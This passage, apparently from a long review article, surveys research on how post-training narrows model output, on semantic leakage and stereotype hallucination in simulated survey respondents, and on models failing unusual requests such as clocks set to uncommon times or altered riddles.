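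Mentions of renewable energy increased the most, while mentions of nuclear power, alternative economic systems and social or political approaches decreased. The log-odds of mentioning renewable energy were 3.8 higher for large tuned models than for smaller base models. Peter and colleagues describe this as about 45 times more likely, but 45 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, the same increase in log-odds would raise that to 83%, or about eight times as often.

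The tuned models also gave shorter answers, which have room for fewer topics, so length could explain some of the losses but not the gains. Similarly, on questions about poverty and homelessness, the tuned models mentioned universal basic income and retraining more often, and landlord reform and pension reform less often. Four recent commercial models mostly matched the tuned models on climate but mentioned nuclear power much more often, so post-training doesn't always suppress the same topics.

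As in *DefaultShift*, the baseline is another model, so the study can't show whether the base models had already dropped topics common in their training text. The gains and losses would be evidence of amplification only if the topics that gained were already the common ones.

### How much post-training explains

Post-training is the best-supported explanation for why assistants give such similar answers to open questions, but it poorly explains the amplified gender skew in OLMo 7B. There, the base model had already increased the skew towards men, and tuning then moved the output towards women.

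The most detailed evidence on diversity comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They prompted versions of OLMo 3 7B with 15 tasks, from mathematics to creative writing, and generated 16 answers to each prompt. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning and expressed each change in diversity as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

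| Training route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (step-by-step reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (direct answers) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model's SFT examples came from two teacher models. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and used a broader range of sources, and diversity rose from 38% to 62% of the base level. Since SFT narrowed the Think model's output but widened Instruct's, the choice of examples evidently matters as well as the method. Switching off the Think model's reasoning didn't restore the lost diversity, which suggests that the answer format wasn't responsible.

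Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on six tasks, counting only correct answers. About 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions and 57% to 64% on mathematics, but less than 10% on one of the two programming tests. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept most of their variety but answered 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

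Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found a steady rise through the same stages. They used 4,442 prompts such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and counted how many produced the same answer in more than 65% of 30 samples. They then set each prompt in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, to see whether the most common answer persisted.

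| Stage of OLMo 3 7B | Prompts with one dominant answer | Favourite survives rewording | Favourite depends on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.8% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After SFT | 35.8% | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After RLVR | 51.5% | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Nearly all of the increase consists of favourites that depend on how the question is worded. Favourites that stay the same when the question is reworded were about as common in the base model as after SFT, and after SFT they were more likely to match the base model's own favourite. The measured effect of post-training will therefore be larger in a study that uses one wording per question than in one that uses many.

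The base model also favours certain answers, even before fine-tuning. When asked for a random number, it answered 1 every time, while the SFT model answered 42 in 73% of samples. The SFT data include an example that answers this request with 42, but Vo and colleagues could trace only a few favourites to a single example. All of these figures come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which exaggerates any model's favourites.

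Post-training can also reverse the effect. When Vo and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT model on varied answers to 60 of these questions, the share of test prompts with one dominant answer fell from 35.8% to 21.0%. Most of the test prompts were new to the model.

Gadhia and colleagues found that variety in meaning generally increased after post-training in the stories they collected, whereas Karouzos and colleagues found that creative writing from the same model family lost about 63% of its variety. Both measured the average distance between numerical representations of the texts. The difference may come from the prompts and the settings. Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model a long set of instructions with a fixed opening line, and their temperatures included 0.2, at which base models often produce repetitive text. Running both sets of prompts at a temperature of 1 would test this explanation.

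No one has yet counted the same attribute in OLMo 3's pretraining text, its tuning responses and its output at every training stage. All three are public, so a researcher could measure how much of the change in output at each stage can be predicted from that stage's data.

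## Testing text generators without their training data

The OLMo comparisons need public training text, and the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't release theirs. Two other tests require access only to a model's outputs. A researcher can add an irrelevant detail to a prompt and measure how much the answer changes, or ask the model how a social group would answer a survey and measure how far its answers differ from the group's real ones. Neither test can establish that a model amplified correlations in its training data, because neither measures the conditional rate in that data.

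### Adding one irrelevant detail

GPT-4o completed the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage, where an irrelevant word in the prompt shifts the output towards things associated with that word. In another of their examples, a prompt about a man who likes koalas produces text in which he loves eating eucalyptus leaves.

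The leakage test pairs each prompt with a control prompt that leaves out the detail, here "He works as a". A similarity program then compares the word "yellow" with both answers. The pair scores 1 if "yellow" is closer to the answer given with the detail, 0 if it is closer to the control answer, and 0.5 if it is equally close to both.

Leak-Rate = average score over all pairs × 100%

If the detail had no effect, each answer in a pair would be the closer one half the time, so the Leak-Rate would be 50%. If the detail decides the answer in a fraction *q* of the pairs and has no effect in the others, the Leak-Rate is *q* + (1 − *q*)/2. A Leak-Rate of 75% then corresponds to leakage in half of the pairs, not three quarters. The score also doesn't measure the size of each change, so "landscape architect" for a man who likes green counts as much as "school bus driver" for one who likes yellow.

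Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts about colours, animals, food, songs, names and idioms, and ran them on 13 GPT and Llama models at four temperatures. Every model scored above 50% with each of three programs that measure text similarity. In the Llama families, versions tuned to follow instructions leaked more than versions that were only pretrained. The table gives the results for BERTScore, a program that compares texts word by word.

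| Model | Pretrained only | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

All the differences except the one for Llama 2 13B were statistically significant. Gonen and colleagues suggest that tuning rewards more specific answers and that models draw the added detail from the prompt, but they didn't test this. For the Llama models, leakage was also highest at a temperature of zero, so random sampling doesn't cause it.

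The Leak-Rate depends more on the choice of similarity program than on the choice of model. GPT-4's Leak-Rate was 61.2% with one program and 84.4% with another, a wider gap than between any two of the 13 models under BERTScore. Two people who compared answers from Llama 3 70B by hand produced a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, while the programs gave 71% to 77%. The two people agreed with each other fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.68) but less well with BERTScore (0.39). The programs seem reliable enough to show that leakage exists, but not to compare models that differ by a few points.

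### Model size and repeated words

*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the original prompts and 720 new ones about colours. The smallest model usually leaked least, but the 3-billion model often leaked more than the 7-billion one. On the colour prompts, the BERTScore results were 61%, 72%, 77% and 73%, from the smallest model to the largest.

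The outputs explain much of this pattern. Whether the house in the first sentence was painted black, green, brown or orange, the smallest model wrote that "she saw a tree in the yard". It barely reacted to the first sentence, so it didn't leak the colour. The 3-billion model tended to copy, putting tangerine orange candles on a cake with tangerine orange icing. Leak-Rate can therefore be low because a model ignores its context or high because it copies from it.

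Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, found the opposite trend in Llama base models: Leak-Rate fell from 83% to 69% as model size increased from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts added whole sentences with an emotional or neutral tone instead of single concepts, which may be why the trends differ. They also object that the usual score compares a single word with a sentence, and a similarity program may not place the two on the same scale. As an alternative, they used a sentiment classifier to check whether a happy or unhappy opening sentence changed the tone of the continuation.

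By that measure, telling a model to ignore irrelevant information didn't help. The average rate across six instruction-tuned models stayed at 70% on hand-written prompts and rose from 74% to 77% on automatically generated ones. But it isn't obvious that the models should have ignored the opening sentence. After "She received an angry phone call", one model wrote that a painting revealed a dark secret about her husband's past, which is a sensible way to continue a story.

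### When the detail belongs to someone else

One explanation for leakage is that the model makes a poor inference about the person. For example, it might infer that a man who likes yellow drives a yellow bus because he might enjoy it. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this explanation by attributing the detail to a different person.

The researchers wrote 246 prompts in three versions. The first used pronouns ("He likes koalas. His favorite food is"), the second used the same name twice, and the third used two different names ("Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"). They tested nine models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each model ten times on every prompt at each of three temperatures.

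When the prompt used two different names, every model's Leak-Rate was still well above 50%, and for four of the nine it was higher than when the names matched. Mentioning koalas in connection with Henry influenced the food a model generated for Michael about as much as mentioning them in connection with Michael would have.

This shows that models can leak without building a profile of one person, though a model could still use one when the names match. Chen, West and Gonen go further and conclude that it rules out profile-building as the reason models leak. The two-name version also leaves another explanation open. A writer who mentions Henry's koalas just before Michael's food usually has a reason, such as a joke or a contrast, and a model trained on such writing would learn to connect the two.

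They then applied the same idea to gender, using 124 things stereotyped as male or female, such as a cosmetics store, a hardware store, ballet, rugby, nursing and calculus. In the direct condition, a person engages with the thing ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the indirect condition, it is only part of the scene ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). The controls replace it with something generic, as in "Someone was walking down the street". The model outputs the person's likely gender.

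In the indirect condition, things associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all 124 things and nine models, the indirect shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as the direct one.

The researchers also measured the effect on the next word, before the model had written anything. They gave the four base models only the opening sentence and compared the probability of words such as "she" with that of words such as "he":

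shift = log-odds of a female word after the opening sentence − log-odds after the control

They reversed the sign for things associated with men, so a positive shift always means a move towards the stereotype.

| Base model | Only in the scene | Engages with it | First shift as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 0.85 | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.93 | 78% |
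| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.71 | 63% |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.81 | 81% |

If a model began at an even split, a shift of 0.66 would make the stereotyped gender 66% likely, and a shift of 0.81 would make it 69% likely. In the indirect condition, 119 of the 124 things shifted the odds in the expected direction.

The average combines a large effect with a small one. Things associated with women shifted the indirect odds by 0.81 to 1.02, and things associated with men by 0.08 to 0.55. Part of this difference comes from the controls, since gender-neutral things such as a coffee shop also shifted the odds towards women, by 0.11 to 0.23. This shift inflates the female effects and reduces the male ones, so it cancels out in the average.

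### Leakage or reasonable inference

A similarity score can't separate leakage from reasonable inference, because a good inference also produces an answer related to the prompt. Smilga gives the example of a house painted green that the model later calls a "green house". The Leak-Rate counts this answer as leakage even though it is correct.

Gonen and colleagues asked their annotators which answer was closer to the detail in the prompt, not which was more sensible, so these judgments can't separate the two either. A better comparison would give the same prompts to people and calculate a Leak-Rate for their answers. Psychologists have long known that people also respond differently to a word after seeing a related one.

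A forced-choice test avoids the similarity program but has the same limitation. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave five leading models a prompt such as "Your word is violin" and then asked for a story. A second model was given two stories written with different words and had to match a given word to its story. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The second model was right 97% to 100% of the time for four of the writers, including GPT-5.4, and 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. So a word in the prompt still shapes what much newer models write. But anyone given a word just before being asked for a story would probably take it as a suggested theme.

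Comparing prompts in which someone engages with a thing (direct) with prompts in which they only pass it (indirect) is more informative, because it varies how relevant the detail is. Chen, West and Gonen treat even the direct prompts as giving no information about gender, which is too strict. If 80% of a cosmetics store's customers are women, a reader told that someone shopped there should raise the odds that the person is a woman from even to 4 to 1, a shift of 1.39 in log-odds. If half of the people who walk past are women, learning that someone walked past shouldn't change the odds. A model that made only reasonable inferences would then show no shift on the indirect prompts, but the base models' shift on them was 81% as large as on the direct prompts.

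Some of the indirect prompts give more evidence about gender than walking past a store does. In one, someone sees an online advert for the store, and advertisers choose their audience. If 60% of the people who see the advert are women, the reasonable shift is 0.41, or 29% of the direct shift. The prompts about occupations are ambiguous. After "Someone mentioned a friend working as a nurse", "she" could refer to the friend, and so could "the person" in the question about gender. Results broken down by wording would show how much these prompts affect the overall result. The cleanest cases are probably the prompts about waiting for a bus in front of a store and parking outside one.

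Even perfect evidence of leakage wouldn't show that a model amplifies correlations in its training data. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger relation between prompt and output than natural text would show, but the Leak-Rate doesn't include a comparison with natural text. They remark that leaked answers read like children's stories. In such stories, a man who likes yellow might well drive a school bus, because authors seldom mention a favourite colour for no reason. If the training text connects such details as often as the model does, the model has reproduced the correlation without amplifying it. Reproducing it might still be undesirable when the model is answering questions about real people.

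### Comparing simulated groups with real answers

The survey test starts from a real difference between two groups and asks whether the model enlarges it. Jeoung and colleagues ran it with the stereotyping formula described earlier, which rests on the "kernel of truth" hypothesis that a stereotype exaggerates something real. In that formula, the predicted mean lies beyond the group's true mean by γ times the true gap between the two groups, so

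γ = (predicted mean − the group's true mean) / (the group's true mean − the other group's true mean)

In one survey question, respondents rate their position on health insurance from 1 (a government plan) to 7 (private insurance). Republicans averaged 4.9 and Democrats 3.1, a gap of 1.8 points. GPT-3.5 placed the Republican Party at 6.9, which is 2.0 points too high, so γ is 2.0/1.8 = 1.11. It placed the Democratic Party at 2.3, which is 0.8 points too low, so γ is 0.44. This put the parties 4.6 points apart. Survey respondents who answered the same question about the parties placed them 2.25 points apart.

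Jeoung and colleagues took ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. They also used a questionnaire about moral values, completed by 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats. They asked six models each question 20 times and calculated γ for Republicans. In the table, the means come from the paper and the medians from its results for individual questions.

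| Who made the prediction | Election survey, mean γ | Election survey, median γ | Moral values, mean γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 0.44 | 0.12 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 1.35 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 1.48 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | – | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | – | 0.90 |

The means are unreliable because γ is calculated by dividing by the true gap. On women's rights, the two parties' supporters were only 0.27 points apart, so small errors gave a γ of 3.26 for the survey respondents and 4.18 for Llama 2. That question accounts for about three quarters of the respondents' mean. The medians are less sensitive to it and show a stronger contrast between people and models.

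A more basic problem is that voters placed themselves on the scale, while the models placed "the Republican Party" or "the Democratic Party". A party's platform can be more extreme than its average supporter, and a model that described such a platform accurately would get a positive γ. The survey data also go back decades, while a model might describe the parties as they are now. The respondents' predictions are a fairer comparison because the respondents were also asked about the parties. The models exaggerated more than the respondents did, so the mismatch can't easily explain the whole result.

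Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four older models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama 3 models) on ten questions from a US survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. They gave each model a real respondent's demographic profile and asked it to predict that person's answer. They measured the gap between the groups most and least likely to choose answers at the high end of the scale. For Sonnet, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the US questions and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey questions. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

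Some of that exaggeration could come from the task. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, the best guess is that any member of the first group agrees and any member of the second doesn't. A model that always makes the best guess turns a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap, just as a classifier can by always picking the most likely label. The researchers also asked for the probability of each answer, which removes this source of exaggeration. Sonnet still overstated how much of the variation in answers group membership explains, by a median of 10 percentage points in both surveys.

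Even that measure combines two errors, exaggerating the difference between groups and understating the disagreement within them. Suppose two equally large groups average 4 and 5, and answers within each have a standard deviation of 1.5. Group membership then explains 10% of the variation. If a model gets both averages right but gives answers with a standard deviation of only 0.5 within each group, membership explains 50%, even though the model hasn't exaggerated the difference between the groups. A test of averages, such as the kernel-of-truth formula, can't detect this loss of variation. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, found it when they asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 about abortion and immigration. The simulated answers were far too uniform and under-represented minority opinions.

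A model can also ignore the group. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and the small changes didn't reliably bring the answers closer to the new group's. When a model's predictions for two groups are identical, the formula gives a γ of −0.5, the opposite of exaggeration. The under-2% figure comes from natural prompting, while Chen, Zhu and Zheng told their models to answer "based only on this profile". Such an instruction might encourage a model to treat identity as decisive.

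### Differences that people don't show

The kernel-of-truth formula assumes there is a real difference to exaggerate. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested a case where there might be almost none. They showed people abstract paintings and Rorschach inkblots and asked what objects, ideas and feelings came to mind. Other participants predicted the responses of two contrasting groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, men and women, or morning and night people. The researchers also gave both tasks to GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B, and assigned the models a group identity for the interpretation task.

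Two language models then predicted the group from the words alone. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows their accuracy averaged over five pairs of groups.

| Source of the words | Classifier | Own interpretations | Predictions about groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4o mini | 53% | 74% |
| People | Llama | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 60% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | Llama | 60% | 86% |
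| Llama | GPT-4o mini | 69% | 90% |
| Llama | Llama | 65% | 84% |

People's own interpretations were almost unrelated to their group, but the models predicted sharply different interpretations for different groups. The models' predictions also moved away in meaning from both the models' own interpretations and people's, while people's predictions stayed closer to what people had seen. The researchers call what the models did stereotype hallucination and contrast it with the human tendency to exaggerate real differences.

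The contrast between people and models is less sharp than those names suggest. If the groups hardly differ, then people who predict differences that a classifier can detect 74% of the time are also inventing some of them. The instructions encouraged this by falsely telling participants that research had found significant differences. The evidence that people stayed closer to reality comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of the words' meanings, which can hide differences along other dimensions.

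Another weakness is that the language models that produced the predictions also served as the classifiers. They may share the stereotypes they are detecting, and could miss real differences that don't match any stereotype. A classifier trained on people's labelled answers would be a better test of whether the groups see the pictures alike. The paper's abstract says hallucination persisted after fine-tuning, but the methods section describes prompting GPT-4o mini with a participant's earlier answers. That experiment covered only individual interpretations, so it doesn't show whether real data would correct the model's predictions about groups.

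Chen, Zhu and Zheng found apparently spurious differences between groups when language models simulated answers to ordinary survey questions. They counted a difference as spurious if it was at most 10 points among real respondents and at least 25 among simulated ones. On the World Values Survey, 28% of the combinations of question and grouping met this test with Sonnet, and up to 41% did with Haiku and the larger Llama. Chance could account for some of these, because each question had about 90 simulated respondents. If 90 people are divided evenly among five groups that don't differ, and half of all answers are at the high end, the highest and lowest groups will still be about 27 points apart on average. But chance is unlikely to explain the most extreme case, in which views on government responsibility differed between education levels by under 5 points among real people and by 74 points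 in the model.

### Why an invented difference isn't amplification

Amplification enlarges a skew in the direction it already has in the baseline. If two groups have the same true mean, the kernel-of-truth formula therefore predicts no difference between them, however large γ is. Suppose both groups have a true average of 4.0 and a model predicts 5.5 for one and 2.5 for the other. No value of γ can produce those predictions. If the true averages are instead 4.1 and 4.0, the first prediction gives a γ of 14, mostly because the formula divides by a gap of only 0.1, so the value can be mistaken for extreme exaggeration.

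The distinction also affects the remedy. Shrinking the predicted gaps could correct a model that exaggerates real differences by a constant factor, but it would not fully remove a gap where no real difference exists.

A pattern in a model's output that isn't found among real people may still come from its training text. For example, political commentary could describe voters as divided on questions where surveys show they hold similar views. A model that reproduced the commentary faithfully would then show more division than the surveys do. Only a comparison with the training text could show whether the model added to the division.

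A researcher can separate exaggeration from invention by using many questions and plotting the predicted gap against the true one. The slope of the line shows how much the model stretches real differences, and its height at a true gap of zero shows how much difference it predicts when there is none. Fitting such lines to Jeoung and colleagues' published averages for the nine seven-point questions gives

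survey respondents: predicted gap = 0.4 + 1.0 × true gap

GPT-3.5: predicted gap = 2.0 + 1.5 × true gap

The respondents slightly overstated each difference but stayed close to the real ones. GPT-3.5 increased the differences by half and added about two points regardless of how much the parties' supporters disagreed. Nine questions are too few to estimate either fitted line precisely, and GPT-3.5 placed Republicans so near the top of the scale on several questions that it had little room to exaggerate the largest gaps further. More questions on which the two parties' supporters agree would give a better estimate of how much difference the model adds when there is none.

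## Measuring failures on explicit requests for unusual outputs

If a prompt asks for a clock showing 2:35 and the picture shows 10:10, the picture is wrong whatever the training data contained. Because the prompt specifies the time instead of leaving it open, a researcher can mark each output right or wrong without estimating a conditional rate. But a high failure rate doesn't show that the model fell back on the common pattern, because the model might draw every clock badly.

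### Pairing each unusual request with a common one

A paired test uses requests that differ only in how common the requested value is. The researcher sorts failed outputs by whether they show the common pattern or some other error.

Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 unusual requests and 5 of 100 common ones, and 34 of the 40 failures on unusual requests show the common pattern. The failure rate is 35 percentage points higher for unusual requests, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 46 points if the outputs are independent. Other errors are about equally frequent in both sets (6 and 5), so nearly all the extra failures show the common pattern.

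The pairing rules out explanations that would affect both kinds of request, such as the model being unable to draw the object or the labeller often misreading it. Sorting the errors rules out the possibility that unusual requests produce more mistakes of every kind. Sorting only helps when the attribute has more than two values, because with two, every error on an unusual request gives the common value.

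It is harder to make the unusual prompt and its comparison prompt equally difficult. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares "a hairy octopus" with "an octopus", which leaves out the texture. "A hairy dog" would be a better comparison because it also combines an animal with a texture.

A model that ignores the request and always produces the common pattern will pass every common request. The 95% success rate in the example therefore shows that the model can draw the common version, but not that it follows instructions. A third set of prompts, which leaves the attribute open, helps test whether ignored requests could explain the reversions. Suppose the common pattern appears in 85% of the outputs for those prompts. If the model treated 40 of the unusual requests as open and followed the other 60, it would produce 34 common patterns and 6 other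 errors, as in the example. If the common pattern appeared in only half of the open outputs, ignoring 40 requests would explain just 20 of the 34 reversions.

### Counter-stereotype prompts

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) gave Stable Diffusion prompts that contradicted a stereotype. For "a white poor person", most images still showed darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes. For an African man and his mansion, the model drew a simple or broken-down house. An ordinary image search returned a photograph of an African man in front of an ornate house, so such images exist on the web.

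One of their examples comes close to a paired test. When they asked DALL·E for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the disabled woman appeared to be listening to someone else. The problem disappeared when they replaced "disabled" with "blonde". The two requests may not be equally hard, though, since hair colour is easier to show than a disability.

Bianchi and colleagues chose striking examples and didn't count failures, so their work shows that these failures happened but not how often. Stable Diffusion matched the gender stated in training captions 98.41% of the time, but that average covers many ordinary requests, and the rate may be lower for unusual ones such as female mechanics. There appears to be no published retest of Bianchi and colleagues' prompts on 2026 models.

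### Clocks set to an uncommon time

Watches in advertisements usually show 10:10, and image generators tend to draw clocks showing that time too. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 image models in October 2026. Each test asked for a picture of three clocks, and in most tests the requested times were 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Two AI models read the clocks without being given the requested times, and a third model or Cazzaniga decided the result when the two readings differed.

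The table gives the results for individual clocks from the 20 models that Cazzaniga classed as current. Two of these models couldn't accept a drawing, so the last column covers 18.

| What the clock showed | No time requested | Time in digits | Hands described in words | Words plus a drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested time | – | 43% | 46% | 83% |
| 10:10 | 74% | 25% | 22% | 5% |
| Swapped or overlapping hands, or another clock's time | – | 8% | 10% | 3% |
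| Some other time, or unreadable | 26% | 24% | 21% | 9% |

Hands pointing in random directions would count as 10:10 only about 1% of the time, so the models are clearly biased towards 10:10. But when the prompt gave the time in digits, only 44% of the wrong clocks showed 10:10. The calculation with open prompts gives a rough estimate of what caused the rest. If 34% of the requests had no effect and the models produced their usual mix of times instead, that would account for the observed 25% of clocks at 10:10 and another 9% at other wrong times. About 23% of all clocks would then be wrong for some other reason, such as difficulty placing the hands.

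The test has no matching requests for 10:10, so half of the paired design is missing, though the other conditions partly make up for this. Only one of the 540 clocks drawn without a requested time was unreadable, so the models can draw a clock. Many could also place the hands correctly when given a reference drawing of the dial. MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10 when the time was given in digits or words, but got all nine pictures right when given the drawing. Some models also copied the drawing's plain style, which may have made the clocks easier to draw or read.

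The best models no longer show these failures. When Cazzaniga gave the time only in digits, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew all three requested times correctly in every picture on both platforms tested. Seedream 5 Pro did too, even though 24 of its 27 clocks showed 10:10 when the prompt didn't specify a time. Ideogram 4.5 showed 10:10 on only 6 of 27 clocks without a specified time, yet it never got all three requested times right from digits. The strength of a model's default therefore isn't enough to determine whether it will follow an explicit request.

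Older open models do much worse. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested Flux.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3.5. Both hands were within 6° of the requested position on less than 1% of the clocks. The average error was about 90°, as expected if the request had no effect. A model that always draws 10:10 would have the same average error as one that places the hands at random, so the average can't show whether a model reverts to 10:10. The distribution of times is more informative. In a separate analysis, 10:10 made up 34% of the readable clocks from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 48% of those from the newer Flux.2.

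Güzelant and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on about 10,000 clock images in which 10:10 was not over-represented. With the time given as text, accuracy stayed below 1%. When they gave the model the angles of the hands as numbers instead, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what read the clocks. The model could therefore learn to draw the times, and its main difficulty was translating the text into hand positions, which training on the balanced images evidently wasn't enough to overcome.

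They found similar failures when they asked for a fraction of a round object, such as 40% of a pizza. The four older models came within 10 percentage points of the request about 20% of the time. Random guessing would do about as well, because a range of 10 points either side covers about a fifth of the possible fractions. The correlation between requested and drawn fractions was close to zero.

### Unusual objects and combinations

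*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image models on 1,092 scenarios. Each scenario had one prompt that followed the ordinary laws of nature or society and another that changed a law and described what should be visible as a result. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, FLUX.2-dev's average score fell from 0.83 on the ordinary prompts to 0.48 on the changed-law prompts, and Nano Banana Pro's fell from 0.93 to 0.76.

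These drops overstate the effect of unfamiliarity. A scene under altered laws can be harder to draw for other reasons, such as having more details to get right. The scoring rule also gives the altered scene a zero if the ordinary version scores below 0.5. If that happened in 10% of scenarios, the rule alone could lower the average score for altered scenes by up to 0.10.

A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to a paired test. Lei and colleagues took 113 rare pairs of concepts and had Gemini 3 Pro write a common counterpart for each. Ten open models scored 0.92 to 0.99 on the common pairs and 0.80 to 0.90 on the rare ones, with each model's score dropping by 0.07 to 0.15. So most requests for rare pairs now succeed. The rare pairs came from an earlier dataset about this kind of failure and may be harder than average. Lei and colleagues didn't count how often the models failed by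 producing the common combination instead.

They then replaced the names of key objects or attributes in the altered scenes with descriptions. Scores rose for all ten models, by 0.01 to 0.09. This fits the idea that a name evokes the object's usual appearance. But a description can also give the model more information about what to draw, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the name.

### Correct answers that are improbable

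For text, *Embers of Autoregression* tested how answer probability affects accuracy on tasks besides the cipher, such as counting the letters in a list. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29. The suggested reason is that 30 is more common in ordinary text.

Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30, so the two tasks are unusually well matched. But a model that answered "30" for every list of about that length would be right on all the lists of 30 and wrong on all the lists of 29. So the accuracy figures alone can't show how much counting GPT-4 did, though a tally of its wrong answers would help.

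*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also generated more hidden reasoning text before giving improbable answers, so the effect can appear in the amount of reasoning as well as in the error rate.

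The model had much less trouble with rare versions of common tasks. It scored 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% for the first letter. Some of these gaps returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. For example, o1-preview was worse at sorting words in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order when every word began with the same letter. Near-perfect scores on the easier tasks therefore don't rule out an effect. GPT-4 and o1-preview are old, and there seems to be no later retest, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

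### Familiar puzzles with altered answers

A small change to a famous puzzle can make the memorised answer wrong. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed 30 riddles in this way. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain.

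Nine models answered 84.9% of the originals correctly but only 50.7% of the altered riddles. About 91% of the errors on the altered riddles involved looking for a trick. In the terms of the worked example, the models failed 15 of 100 common requests and 49 of 100 unusual ones, and about 45 of those 49 failures came from reverting to the usual approach. People answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles correctly, so the altered riddles weren't simply harder.

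The researchers also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more accurate they were on it and the less accurate they were on its altered version. This is good evidence that familiarity itself causes the errors, because difficulty alone would be unlikely to raise accuracy on one version and lower it on the other.

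In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) used a further control. They altered well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious, then rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles in new settings with the same logic. For example, a puzzle about chameleons that change colour became one about football fans who change teams.

| Model | Original puzzle | Altered puzzle | Altered puzzle in a new setting |
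|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because both cover easy puzzles with the same logic. Familiar wording lowered accuracy by 5 to 19 points in these models, which accounts for only part of the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 45% of the altered puzzles wrong and still got 34% wrong in the new setting. The control may understate the effect of memory, since a model could recognise the chameleon puzzle even when it is rewritten to be about football.

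The content of the errors suggests that memory plays a larger role. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 36 wrong answers on the full set of 97 altered puzzles, 20 of which followed the original puzzle's solution almost exactly.

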